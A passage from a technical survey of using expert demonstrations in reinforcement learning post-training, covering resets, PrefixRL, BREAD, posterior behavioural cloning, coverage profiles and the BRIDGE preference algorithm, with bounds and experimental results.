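| Supervised fine-tuning | 31.6% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 52.6% |
| PPO, the standard reinforcement learning method | 62.3% |
| PPO with resets | 70.2% |

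In the theory, the resets use samples from the fine-tuned model, but this experiment used the human-written summaries. The fine-tuned model had already trained on those summaries, so the resets got more out of the same demonstrations. In a separate run, the win rate was 60.7% without resets, 61.7% when a quarter of the completions started from a reset, and 68.5% when all of them did. Each figure comes from 600 test posts, with a standard error of about two percentage points.

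### PrefixRL

When a program can check the answer, the learner needs no reward model. *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies resets for this case with a method called PrefixRL, which targets problems so hard that a model almost never samples a correct answer. The usual update compares each response's reward with the average for the same problem, so if every response fails, the model learns nothing from them.

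Setlur and colleagues sample from the base model until it has produced one correct response to each problem. These responses serve as the demonstrations, so the method needs no outside expert. Cutting each response at several points gives a set of prefixed problems, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{pre}}$, each consisting of a problem and the start of a correct solution. The model then trains on these and on the original problems $\mathcal{D}$:

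$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_{x_{\text{pre}} \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{pre}}} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_{\text{pre}})}\big[r(x_{\text{pre}}, y)\big] + \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big]$$

The reward $r$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The update excludes the prefix tokens, so the model is not trained to imitate them.

Training on prefixed problems could favour a policy that finishes solutions well but cannot start them. Suppose each problem has three prefixed versions. One policy solves all three but never the original, for a total of 3. Another always solves the original and solves each prefixed version 60% of the time, for a total of 2.8. If these were the only two policies available, the objective would favour the first, even though it never solves the original problem.

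The consistency theorem rules this out if every recorded response is correct and the policy class $\Pi$ contains a policy $\mu$ that always reproduces the recorded responses. Each problem can add at most 1 to the objective, and $\mu$ scores 1 on all of them. Any policy that maximises the objective must therefore also score 1 on every problem, including the originals.

#### The bound

The analysed algorithm picks a random position in a recorded response. Half of the time it writes the recorded next token, and half of the time it samples one from the current model, which then completes the response. From $N$ such completions it fits a critic $\hat Q$, which predicts the chance of success, and updates the policy by $\pi_{t+1}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_t(a \mid s)\, e^{\eta \hat Q(s,a)}$, where $\eta$ is a step size. After $T$ updates it returns $\bar\pi_T$, an equal mixture of all the policies along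 the way. If $J$ is the average reward on the original problems and $\pi_0$ is the base model, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi) - J(\bar\pi_T) \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_0)}{T}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(T|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

This also requires that the critic class $\mathcal{F}$ be finite and contain the true value function of every policy in $\Pi$, and that the base model give every recorded response a positive probability, so that the KL divergence is finite.

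The KL term measures how far the base model has to move to reproduce the recordings, and it equals the average of $-\log \pi_0(y \mid x)$ over them. A base policy that acts at random produces the correct sequence for the ten-step lock with a probability of about one in a million, which makes the KL term $10 \log 4 \approx 13.9$. The term therefore adds only a linear dependence on the number of steps to the bound, even though the chance of success shrinks exponentially.

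Setlur and colleagues say the divergence grows only like $\log R$ if the base model needs at most $R$ attempts per problem, which gives about 9 for 10,000 attempts. This applies to a policy that reproduces the whole range of the base model's correct responses, but the theorem's $\mu$ always writes the one recorded response. If that response has 10,000 tokens and the base model gives each a probability of 0.8, the divergence for $\mu$ is about 2,200. Ignoring constants, reducing the KL term to 0.1 then takes about 220,000 updates instead of 920.

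The printed bound also lacks a factor that depends on the horizon. The performance difference lemma sums the losses over all $H$ steps, but the proof averages them. A policy that plays nine steps of the lock correctly and always misses the tenth loses the whole reward, although its average loss per step is 0.1. Restoring the factor gives $\sqrt{H\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\pi_0)/T} + H\sqrt{\log(T|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)/N}$, where the divergence is measured over whole responses. This is still polynomial in $H$, like the bound of Chang and colleagues.

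#### The exponential separation

Setlur and colleagues also prove that the gap between PrefixRL and standard reinforcement learning can be exponential. They state that for some reward and base model,

$$J(\bar\pi_T^{\text{prefix}}) - J(\bar\pi_T^{\text{standard}}) \ge 1 - TN e^{-H}$$

as long as the total number of episodes, $TN$, is much smaller than $e^H$. The example is a lock with two actions per step and no visible dead ends, for which the proof gives $2^{-H}$ rather than $e^{-H}$. With 30 steps, a standard learner has less than a 0.1% chance of seeing any reward in a million episodes, and without a reward it can only guess.

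The example compares learners with and without a demonstration, and the demonstration is the optimal path. Behaviour cloning would solve it immediately, so the gap between the learners shows that having a demonstration helps, but not that resetting to its states works better than imitating it. The analysed algorithm also takes the demonstrated action half the time, so its success does not come from the states alone.

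#### Experiments, and an effect the theory does not explain

The experiments do compare resets with imitation. Setlur and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and a Llama-3.1-8B model that they had fine-tuned on reasoning examples. They chose 1,000 mathematics problems that the Llama model had failed in all 512 attempts. For each problem, they made three versions that included the start of the recorded solution, cut off between 40% and 80% of the way through. The strongest baseline was standard reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning on the same recorded solutions.

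PrefixRL was about twice as compute-efficient as this baseline, even counting the compute used to find the correct solutions. With equal compute, its final accuracy on the original training problems was 45 percentage points above the baseline's for Llama (more than three times as high) and 30 points above it for Qwen. Setlur and colleagues attribute part of the baseline's weakness to less diverse responses after fine-tuning. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition outside the training set, PrefixRL raised first-attempt accuracy by 12% over the same baseline. Setlur and colleagues also report a rise from 38.2% to 61.3% for Llama but don't name the baseline.

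Training only on prefixed problems also improved accuracy on the original ones, which Setlur and colleagues call back-generalisation. This transfer to untrained states would be impossible in a tabular setting, where each prefix has its own policy. The theorem doesn't explain it, because the analysed algorithm trains at every position, including the first. When the training prefixes included fairly short ones, accuracy rose first on problems with similar prefixes, then on those with shorter ones, and finally on those with none. With only very long prefixes, the transfer was slower but still measurable after 800 updates.

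One possible explanation is that the model learns to finish from certain intermediate states and sometimes reaches them by itself. Setlur and colleagues found evidence that training on prefixed problems also changes how the model begins its responses to the original problems. On one problem, about 90% of the model's responses to prefixed versions initially mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, which appeared in many of the prefixes. During training this share fell, and a different approach, initially in under 2% of responses, became more common. The opening parts of responses to the original problem changed in the same way, although the model had not trained on them. This suggests that the model shares internal representations between prefixed and original problems, but the analysis covers only two problems.

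The transfer also depended on how closely the problems were related. In another test, the model saw a solved problem before attempting a different one. When both involved matching pairs under constraints, training raised the chance of success within four attempts to 63% on the target problem and 60% on the example problem. Training on the target problem alone reached only 18%. An unrelated example gave no such benefit.

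### When the learner cannot copy the expert

A small model may be unable to learn from a stronger model's solutions because each step skips too much. *BREAD* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) represents this with a random walk. The states are numbered from 0 to $K$, and the only reward comes from reaching $K$ within $L$ steps. The expert reaches $K$ in $T$ jumps of about $K/T$ states each. The student can move only one state at a time and at first goes left or right with equal probability.

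Supervised fine-tuning has no effect here, because the student cannot make any of the expert's jumps. Reinforcement learning also gets little reward signal, because a random walk typically needs about $K^2$ steps to travel a distance of $K$. The chance of reaching the goal within $L$ steps is at most $2e^{-K^2/2L}$. With up to $e^{K^2/4L}$ attempts, the student therefore sees no reward with probability at least $1 - 2e^{-K^2/4L}$.

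The reset version starts the student at the expert's last state before the goal. Once the student reaches the goal, the algorithm stores the path. The student then starts one expert state earlier and only has to reach the stored path. This repeats back to the beginning. Each stretch has length $K/T$ and takes about $(K/T)^2$ steps, so all $T$ stretches take about $K^2/T$ steps. If the jumps are equal and $L \ge 5K^2/T$, then $t$ attempts per stretch produce a complete path with probability at least $1 - Te^{-t}$.

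Suppose the goal is 1,000 states away, the expert makes 200 jumps of five states, and $L$ is 25,000. The reset method needs ten attempts per stretch, or 2,000 in total, to succeed with a probability of about 99%. Without resets, the chance of success is at most about four in a billion per attempt. But if the goal is only 125 states away, so that the expert makes 25 jumps of five states, and $L$ is again $5K^2/T$, the random walk reaches the goal about once in 40 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning then has rewards to learn from.

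The failure also depends on the student being no more likely to move right than left. If it moved right 55% of the time, it would cover the 1,000 states in about 10,000 steps on average, well within the limit. A pretrained language model usually has some tendency to move towards a solution, and it can often learn something from an expert's solution even if it can't reproduce every step. The setup also assumes that the student can continue from any expert state, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a real model may fail to follow the expert's argument even when it sees the full solution. Their proof covers an algorithm that stores and replays a path for one task, so it doesn't address generalisation to new problems.

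The method they tested on language models instead uses GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same problem. If all the responses fail, the method uses binary search to look for a portion of the expert's solution that lets some responses, but not all, succeed. On the NuminaMath-CoT benchmark, a model with 3 billion parameters reached 64.7% accuracy with this method, compared with 53.7% for fine-tuning followed by GRPO and 47.5% for GRPO alone. The method matched the accuracy of fine-tuning followed by GRPO in a quarter of the training steps. On MATH, an easier benchmark, the model reached 84.3% with this method and 84.6% with fine-tuning followed by GRPO.

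## Starting from a cloned policy, and whether it still samples the expert's actions

Resets require a way to put the learner into a recorded state, but the more usual warm start needs only the cloned policy. The learner plays whole episodes with it, sees which ones earn a reward, and makes the actions in those episodes more likely. If the clone gives an action zero probability, the learner never samples it and so never finds out what it earns. Many update rules also multiply the old probability by some factor, as the PrefixRL algorithm does, so a probability of zero never changes.

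### How cloning drops an action

Wagenmaker and colleagues measure this with demonstrator action coverage. A policy $\pi$ has it with parameter $\gamma > 0$ if, at every step, in every state and for every action,

$$\pi_h(a \mid s) \ge \gamma\, \pi^E_h(a \mid s)$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$, the learner tries each of the expert's actions at least a tenth as often as the expert does in the same state. The condition does not depend on which of those actions are good, so it can't guarantee that further training succeeds. Without this condition, further training may not even match the expert.

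Suppose the expert takes a particular action 5% of the time in some state. If the demonstrations visit that state 20 times, the probability that the action never appears there is $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$. The clone copies the recorded frequencies, so it then gives the action zero probability. With 100 visits, the chance of missing the action falls to about 0.6%.

A clone that loses one of the expert's rare actions may have nearly the same value as the expert and still prevent later learning from finding the best action. Wagenmaker and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions. Action 1 earns nothing. Either action 2 or action 3 earns 1, and the learner doesn't know which. The expert plays action 1 with probability 0.96 and each of the others with probability 0.02, so its value is 0.02. After 16 demonstrations, there is a 52% chance that the clone plays only action 1. Its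 value is then only 0.02 below the expert's, but a learner that samples from it never sees a reward. That learner can only guess between actions 2 and 3, so it earns 0.5 less on average than the best policy. A learner that sampled from the expert's own policy would see a reward after about 50 tries and would then know the best action.

### Where to add the noise

One repair is to play a random action with probability $\alpha$ and follow the clone otherwise, so that every action has a probability of at least $\alpha/A$. But this also adds noise in states where the clone is already right. In the ten-step lock with four actions, setting $\alpha = 0.1$ lowers a perfect clone's success rate from 100% to 46%.

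Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that, on some tasks, a clone with uniform noise stays within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's value only if the noise level $\gamma$ is at most $64\varepsilon/A$. If $\varepsilon$ is the tabular cloning rate, the number of attempts needed to find a rare action grows almost in proportion to the number of demonstrations $n$, because more demonstrations shrink $\varepsilon$ and so lower the limit on $\gamma$.

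In their example, half the episodes start in a chain where one wrong action loses the whole reward. The other half start in one of many states where the expert tosses a coin between two actions. Some of these states are so rare that they appear about once in the data, and a single recording shows only one of the two actions. However, the missing action is worth very little in this example. Losing it costs on the order of $\varepsilon/n$ relative to the best policy. (The theorem states a shortfall relative to the expert, but the proof only shows one relative to the best policy.)

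They instead add noise only where the data are thin. They start from a uniform prior over the expert's possible policies, update it on the demonstrations, and average over the posterior. The resulting posterior policy matches the smoothed estimate in *Demonstration-Regularized RL*, which adds one imaginary observation of every action. It assigns the action missing from 20 visits a probability of 1/24, or about 4%, which is close to the expert's 5%. If the action were missing from 1,000 visits, its probability would be only 1/1,004.

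The final policy, called posterior behavioural cloning, follows the posterior with probability $\alpha = 1/\max\{A, H, \log(Hn)\}$ and the clone otherwise. To compare it with uniform noise, suppose there are 1,000 demonstrations. In 980 of them, a perfect expert opens the ten-step lock. The other 20 start in a side state where the expert plays one of the four available actions 5% of the time, but none of the 20 shows that action.

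| Starting policy | Probability of the missing action | Visits to the side state before trying it, on average | Failures on the lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 5% | 20 | 0% |
| Clone | 0 | never tries it | 0% |
| Clone with uniform noise, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 2.5% | 40 | 54% |
| Clone with uniform noise, $\alpha = 0.0004$ | 0.01% | about 9,800 | 0.3% |
| Posterior alone | 4.2% | 24 | 3% |
| Clone mixed with the posterior, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.42% | 240 | 0.3% |

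For the same damage to the lock, the posterior mixture tries the missing action about 41 times as often as uniform noise does. (The version in the theorem smooths somewhat more when $Hn$ is larger than about $e^A$, which the table leaves out.)

Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that the mixture keeps the tabular cloning rate and has demonstrator action coverage with $\gamma$ of about $1/(A+H)$, up to logarithmic factors. This value of $\gamma$ holds for actions the expert plays with probability up to about $1/A$. For more common actions, the guarantee can be weaker by another factor of $A$.

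A small enough mixing weight preserves the cloning rate. If the expert visits a state with probability $w$ at some step, the demonstrations contain about $wn$ visits to it, and the posterior moves roughly $A/(wn)$ of the probability there away from the recorded frequencies. Each misplaced action lowers the return by at most $H$, and the state comes up with probability $w$, so $w$ cancels and the loss is about $AH/n$ per state and step. Summing over $S$ states and $H$ steps gives $AH^2S/n$, which a mixing weight of at most $1/A$ reduces to the cloning rate, $H^2S/n$. The weight also has to be at most $1/H$, because the clone sometimes reaches states with little data, where the posterior is close to random.

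No method that keeps the cloning rate can do much better. Suppose there is one state with ten actions, and the expert plays the best action except about once in 2,000 tries, when it plays one particular other action. A set of 1,000 demonstrations misses that action 61% of the time, and the learner then can't tell which of the nine it is. To be safe, it must spread some probability over all nine, but this lowers its value, so the total must be small enough to keep the cloning rate. Wagenmaker and colleagues use an example of this kind to derive an upper limit on $\gamma$ of order $\log n / A$. The mixture comes close to this limit when $H$ is no larger than $A$. The rare action in their example earns nothing, so the limit applies to covering everything the expert does, whether or not it is useful.

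### Tests with robot arms

A robot arm's actions are continuous, so the learner can't count them. Wagenmaker and colleagues instead train several predictors of the expert's action, each on a different random resample of the demonstrations. Where the predictors disagree, the demonstrations provide little information about what the expert would do. They add noise to the recorded actions in proportion to this disagreement, then fit a generative model to the noisy actions in the usual way. The method requires no reinforcement learning before fine-tuning starts.

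In one of their tests, the starting policy attempted each task 2,000 times, and the learner fitted a value function to the successes and failures. The final evaluation used best-of-$N$ sampling, in which the policy proposed $N$ actions at every step and the robot took the one with the highest estimated value. The table shows success rates on simulated tasks. Lift, Can and Square come from the Robomimic simulator, and the last row averages 16 kitchen tasks from the Libero simulator.

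| Task | Clone | Same noise everywhere | Posterior noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 68.1% | 76.1% | 81.3% |
| Can | 76.9% | 82.4% | 84.5% |
| Square | 54.4% | 54.2% | 56.8% |
| Libero, 16 tasks | 36.3% | 47.6% | 63.4% |

On the three Robomimic tasks, the difference between the two kinds of noise could be due to chance, and with 1,000 attempts uniform noise did slightly better on Can. On the Libero tasks the difference is clear. The three Libero policies had similar success rates before any learning (22.2%, 20.9% and 23.5%), so these rates were almost no use for predicting how much each policy would improve.

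With two other fine-tuning algorithms, posterior noise roughly halved the number of samples needed to reach 75% success on some tasks. Wagenmaker and colleagues also tested a real robot arm, using ten demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot. After 100 practice attempts, the clone improved from 3 successes in 20 trials to 5, and the policy with posterior noise improved from 7 to 13. When the task was to pick up a banana instead, the clone went from 2 to 10 and the other policy from 4 to 16. With only 20 trials per policy, a difference as large as 16 against 10 would arise by chance about one time in ten.

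Two further checks show where the gain comes from. The first separated the policy that collects the practice data from the policy that proposes actions afterwards, using the Lift task:

| Policy that collects the data | Clone proposes actions | Posterior policy proposes actions |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | 68.1% | 82.7% |
| Posterior policy | 29.4% | 81.3% |

Data from the clone were good enough to learn which actions work, but the clone seldom sampled those actions as candidates for the value function to choose from. In the three-action example, by contrast, the learner could not find out which action was good.

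The second check varied the number of demonstrations on Square. This heavily affected the results of fine-tuning from the clone but hardly affected those of fine-tuning from the posterior policy. With 50 demonstrations, the two performed equally well. The theory predicts this because the posterior policy approaches the clone as the number of demonstrations grows.

### Coverage of whole responses

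Demonstrator action coverage compares the policy's probability of each single action with the expert's, but these ratios multiply over a response. Even if $\gamma$ is 0.9 for every token, a long response can be far less likely under a language model than under the expert.

Chen and colleagues therefore compare whole responses. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ drawn from the expert, their coverage profile is

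$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi^E \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \mathbb{P}_{x,\; y \sim \pi^E}\left[\frac{\pi^E(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

A smaller value is better. If $\text{Cov}_{100} = 0.03$, then 3% of the expert's responses are at least 100 times rarer under the model.

The coverage profile is closely linked to best-of-$N$ sampling. Let $\text{Cov}_N$ be the model's coverage profile for any given target policy. Chen and colleagues show that if $\text{Cov}_N$ is at most one half, drawing $2N\log(1/\varepsilon)$ responses from the model and keeping the best one gives a reward within $\text{Cov}_N + \varepsilon$ of the target's. For $N = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that means about 920 draws. Conversely, for every model and target there is a reward function for which the best of $N$ draws falls short of the target's reward by at least half of $\text{Cov}_{2N}$. This function gives a reward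 of 1 to exactly those responses that are at least $2N$ times rarer under the model than under the target. The model's chance of producing a rewarded response in $N$ draws is then at most half the target's chance in one draw.

These results show that coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-$N$ sampling. Chen and colleagues don't prove the same for reinforcement learning, and they say its minimal requirements are still unclear.

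The target can be a policy other than the expert, and a natural choice is the expert restricted to correct answers. If the expert answers correctly 10% of the time, this target gives each correct answer ten times the expert's probability. A model that fails to cover a fraction $c$ of the expert's responses may then fail to cover up to $10c$ of the target's. A less accurate expert therefore has to be covered more completely to guarantee the same coverage of the target.

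### Why a low loss is a poor guide

Developers usually judge a fine-tuned model by its cross-entropy, the average of $-\log \hat\pi$ over recorded responses. For a fixed expert, this equals the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^E \,\|\, \hat\pi)$ plus a constant. The KL divergence is the mean of $\log(\pi^E/\hat\pi)$ over the expert's responses, while the coverage profile is the chance that the same quantity is at least $\log N$. A small mean limits how often large values can occur, and Chen and colleagues show that for $N > e$

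$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi^E \,\|\, \hat\pi) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi^E \,\|\, \hat\pi)}{\log(N/e)}$$

Some pairs of policies come very close to this bound, so it can't be tightened much in general. It is also weak, because if the KL divergence of whole responses is 2, guaranteeing a profile of at most 0.1 takes $N = e^{21}$, or about 1.3 billion.

The bound gets worse for long responses, because the KL divergence of a response is the sum of the divergences of its tokens. Chen and colleagues prove that even for a class of models with a single parameter, the divergence of a response can be at least $H/(4n)$ with probability at least one quarter.

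A large divergence can come from a small share of the prompts. Suppose the demonstrations lack one kind of prompt that makes up 1% of all prompts. On these prompts the model's log-ratio averages 0.5 per token, and on all others the model matches the expert. The KL divergence is then 0.5 with 100-token responses and 5 with 1,000-token responses. For $N = 1{,}000$, this raises the bound above from 8% to 85%. The true profile is at most 1% at either length, because only responses to the missing kind of prompt can be uncovered, and each counts once however large its log-ratio is.

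The expert sometimes plays the action missing from 20 visits and the clone never does, so the KL divergence in that state is infinite, but $\text{Cov}_N$ there is exactly 0.05 for every $N$ above the ratios of the other actions. Chen and colleagues show in a similar two-outcome example that the profile is at most of order $\log(1/\delta)/n$ with probability $1-\delta$, however rare the second outcome is. The data will almost certainly contain that outcome if its probability is well above $1/n$, and missing it adds little to the profile if its probability is lower.

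### What maximum likelihood guarantees

Their main theorem extends this from two outcomes to general model classes. Let $K(\alpha)$ be the smallest number of reference models such that, for every model in the class $\Pi$, one of them assigns every response a log-probability within $\alpha$ of that model's. This is a measure of how rich the class is at a resolution of $\alpha$. If $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy and $N \ge 8$, the maximum likelihood policy satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

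$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi^E \,\|\, \hat\pi) \lesssim \frac{1}{\log N}\,\min_{\alpha > 0}\left\{\frac{\log K(\alpha)}{n} + \alpha\right\} + \frac{\log K(c \log N) + \log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

where $c$ is a constant. The length of the response appears only if it makes the class richer. The first term depends on fine differences between models but shrinks as $N$ grows. The second treats models as the same if their log-probabilities differ by less than about $\log N$, so it ignores most of the detail in a rich class.

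For a finite class, both terms are at most of order $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. With a million candidate models, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$, this bound is about 0.2%, ignoring constants.

The proof relies on how heavily maximum likelihood penalises a missed response. Suppose a model gives 50 of 1,000 recorded responses less than a thousandth of the expert's probability. Its log-likelihood on those 50 is then below the expert's by at least $50 \times \log 1{,}000 \approx 345$. To have the highest likelihood overall, it must make up this difference on the other 950. But a wrong model can fit data better than the true one only by luck, and the chance that it makes the data $k$ times likelier is at most $1/k$. Even among a million models, it is very unlikely that any would gain much more than 20 in log-likelihood this way, so maximum likelihood almost certainly won't choose a model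 with such poor coverage. The argument works however far below a thousandth of the expert's probability the model goes, whereas the KL divergence is hard to control because it depends on that distance.

For models whose log-probabilities are linear in $d$ known features, the bound is about $d/n$ times a factor that grows only logarithmically with the length $H$. When there are more features than data, the bound instead depends on $\sqrt{\sigma^2_\star/(n \log N)}$, where $\sigma^2_\star$ is roughly the number of tokens that are still uncertain given the preceding text. In a long proof, $\sigma^2_\star$ can be much smaller than $H$ because most tokens may be nearly determined by what precedes them. If every token is uncertain, $\sigma^2_\star$ grows with $H$, and so does the bound.

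The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact maximum of the likelihood. Chen and colleagues prove that ordinary stochastic gradient descent, with one pass over the data, can leave a profile of order $H/(n\log N)$. In the linear models they study, scaling each gradient to a similar size removes this dependence on the length $H$. If the model class doesn't contain the expert's policy, maximum likelihood may choose a model with gaps in its coverage even though another model in the class has none.

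### When the loss improves and coverage gets worse

Chen and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths through graphs. Each prompt lists the edges of a graph with eight layers of four nodes between the start and the goal. Most nodes are dead ends, but two of the layers offer a choice of two good nodes, so there are four valid paths. The expert always chooses among them using a rule about odd and even numbers. It follows one rule in 90% of the graphs and the opposite rule in the other 10%. The prompt determines which rule applies, but in a way too complicated for the model to learn.

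The KL divergence fell throughout fine-tuning. Coverage improved at first, then got worse over the second half, as fitting the common rule better made the model fit the rarer one worse. The coverage profile predicted the success of best-of-$N$ sampling better than the KL divergence did when $N$ was large, and about equally well when $N$ was small.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model can't distinguish the two kinds of graph and follows the common rule with probability $q$. If $q = 0.5$, the KL divergence is 0.69, the first attempt matches the expert half the time, and at least one of five attempts does so 96.9% of the time. If $q = 0.9$, the KL divergence is at its minimum of 0.33 and the first attempt matches the expert 82% of the time. But the best-of-five success rate falls to 94.1%, because on the rarer graphs at least one of five attempts matches the expert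 only 41% of the time. A developer comparing loss or first-attempt accuracy would choose the second model, even though the first is the better starting point for a learner that can draw five responses and recognise a good one.

A second experiment varied the path length, with 8, 16 or 24 layers between start and goal. In 5% of the graphs, half of the layers offered two good nodes, and the expert chose between them by a rule that the model had too little data to learn. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to the length, but the coverage profile did not change. A model that guesses between the two nodes in each of those layers would produce the same pattern. These graphs would contribute 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42 to its KL divergence at the three lengths, while the share of responses at least ten times less likely under the model than under the expert would stay at 5%.

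A developer can't compute the coverage profile directly, because it depends on the expert's unknown probabilities. Chen and colleagues instead propose a tournament between saved versions of a model. For each version, they count the recorded responses that are at least $N$ times likelier under each rival, and keep the largest of these counts. They then choose the version whose largest count is smallest. In the first graph experiment, this method picked models with better best-of-$N$ success than choosing by KL divergence did.

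The loss still has some use, however. In the language-model experiments of *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), the loss on held-out data and the success rate within 64 attempts both predicted well how models would rank after reinforcement learning, with rank correlations of at least 0.90 when the models were trained on the same dataset. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that lowering the fine-tuning loss helped later reinforcement learning only up to a point. *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) targets coverage directly by dropping sequences the model already fits, so that training concentrates on the rest.

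### Does cloning cover the expert?

Wagenmaker and colleagues conclude that cloning can fail to cover the expert's actions, while Chen and colleagues conclude that it covers them well. Both can be true of the same clone because they measure coverage differently. Demonstrator action coverage depends on the worst action in the worst state, while the coverage profile weights each failure by how often the expert does what the clone misses. In the three-action example, a clone that plays only action 1 after 16 demonstrations has no demonstrator action coverage, because its ratio for actions 2 and 3 is zero. Its coverage profile is 0.04 for every $N$ above 1, which is good for 16 demonstrations.

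Which measure is more informative depends on how much of the reward lies in the missing part. If an expert succeeds 90% of the time, missing 4% of its behaviour lowers the success rate by at most 4 percentage points. In the three-action example, the expert succeeds only 2% of the time, and every success lies in the missing 4%. The target restricted to successes gives the good action 50 times the expert's probability, and $50 \times 0.04 = 2$, so the result of Chen and colleagues guarantees nothing here either. They assume that the data contain good responses with a reasonable probability, which is not true of this expert's data.

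More demonstrations help with both measures. With 200 demonstrations instead of 16, the chance of missing a given action that the expert takes 2% of the time falls to about 2%. In a large environment, though, some states will always appear in the data only once or twice. These states have little effect on an average over the expert's behaviour, but a condition on every state fails if the cloned policy misses an expert action in even one of them.

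The model class also affects whether the clone still samples the expert's actions. In Wagenmaker and colleagues' theory, the clone is a table that learns about each state separately. Suppose there are 1,000 states with 20 visits each, and the expert plays a certain action 5% of the time in all of them. In about 360 states, the action never appears in the data, so the table drops it. A model that fits one frequency to all the states learns from all 20,000 visits and estimates the 5% to within a few tenths of a percentage point. In Chen and colleagues' theorem, this difference appears in $K$, which is far larger for the table.

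A neural network generalises in a similar way, although how well depends on the task. It never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, but this helps little because an overconfident network can give a good action a probability of one in a billion. Wagenmaker and colleagues note that the failures they describe would remain under the gradient scaling proposed by Chen and colleagues, because better optimisation can't reveal an action that the data don't contain.

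The tabular posterior would not work for text as it stands. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the imaginary observations, one per token, would far outweigh 20 real ones, and $\gamma$ would be about 1/50,000. A useful prior for text has to give plausible continuations more probability than nonsense. Wagenmaker and colleagues leave open whether their method helps language models.

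## Using demonstrations to rule out candidate policies before asking for preferences

If an expert always follows the best policy, every demonstration is evidence against the policies that would have acted differently. A learner can therefore discard most candidates first and ask people to compare only the rest. Macuglia and colleagues do this with an algorithm called BRIDGE, which runs only policies within a certain distance of the one cloned from the demonstrations.

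### The distance and the ball

BRIDGE uses the Hellinger distance between the trajectories that two policies produce. If $P^{\pi}(\tau)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ produces trajectory $\tau$, the distance $D$ is defined by

$$D(\pi,\pi')^2 = 1 - \sum_{\tau} \sqrt{P^{\pi}(\tau)\,P^{\pi'}(\tau)}$$

The distance $D$ is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies that have no trajectory in common. For two deterministic policies in the same environment, $D^2$ is the probability that an episode reaches a state where they would choose different actions. Two such policies at distance 0.1 therefore disagree in 1% of episodes.

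The theory covers finite environments and deterministic policies that use the same rule at every step. From $n$ demonstrations, BRIDGE clones the expert, estimates the transition probabilities by counting, and draws a ball around the clone with radius

$$r_n = \frac{c_1}{\sqrt n} + \frac{c_2}{\sqrt n}\left(1 + \sqrt{H\Big(1 + \frac{2c_1}{\gamma_{\min}\sqrt n}\Big)}\right)$$

where $c_1 = \sqrt{4S\log(2A/\delta)}$ and $c_2 = \sqrt{4S^2A\log(2nH/\delta)}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the ball contains the expert's policy.

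The radius is the sum of three errors. The first is the clone's distance from the expert. The other two arise because BRIDGE has to compute distances with estimated transition probabilities, which distort both the expert's trajectories and the clone's. The distortion of the clone's trajectories is harder to bound, because the estimates are accurate where the expert went and the clone may go elsewhere. The bound therefore depends on $\gamma_{\min}$, the smallest nonzero probability with which the expert visits any state-action pair at any step. If the clone is close to the expert, it visits each pair with nearly the same probability as the expert. Because the expert's probability is at least $\gamma_{\min}$ for every pair it visits, the small difference also bounds the ratio of the clone's probability to the expert's on those pairs.

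This argument only works for pairs that the expert sometimes visits. A clone that makes a mistake can reach pairs that the demonstrations don't cover. These pairs are negligible in the regret proof because the best policy avoids them, but the learner's own policies may still visit them.

### Choosing what to compare

BRIDGE assumes that the learner knows a feature vector $\phi(\tau)$ for every trajectory, with length at most $B$, and that the total reward is a weighted sum of these features. The weights are unknown. In each round the learner

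1. estimates the weights from all comparisons so far;
2. removes any policy in the ball that another policy in the ball clearly beats, allowing for the uncertainty about weights and transitions;
3. picks the two remaining policies whose comparison is most uncertain;
4. plays one episode with each, asks which was better, and adds both episodes to its transition data.

Policies that are close in Hellinger distance also have similar average features. If two policies differ in 1% of episodes, the other 99% contribute equally to both averages, so the averages can't be far apart. Macuglia and colleagues use the general inequality

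$$\|\phi(\pi) - \phi(\pi')\| \le 2\sqrt2\, B\, D(\pi,\pi')$$

where $\phi(\pi)$ is the average feature vector under $\pi$. Inside the ball, feature differences are therefore of order $1/\sqrt n$.

This matters because the learner's uncertainty about the reward accumulates with the squared feature differences of the policies it compares. Without demonstrations each squared difference can be of order 1, and they add up to order $T$ over $T$ rounds. Inside the ball they add up to only about $T/n$. This sum enters the regret bound through a logarithm. Leaving out other logarithms and factors that depend on the environment, the main theorem states that

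$$\text{Regret}(T) \lesssim \sqrt{T\log\Big(1+\frac{T}{n}\Big)} + \sqrt{\frac{T}{n\,\gamma_{\min}}}$$

For a fixed number of rounds, the bound goes to zero as the number of demonstrations grows. The second term can be large if the expert rarely visits some state. For example, if the expert visits a state once in 1,000 episodes, $\gamma_{\min}$ is at most 0.001, and the learner needs 1,000 times as many demonstrations to make the term as small as it would be with $\gamma_{\min} = 1$.

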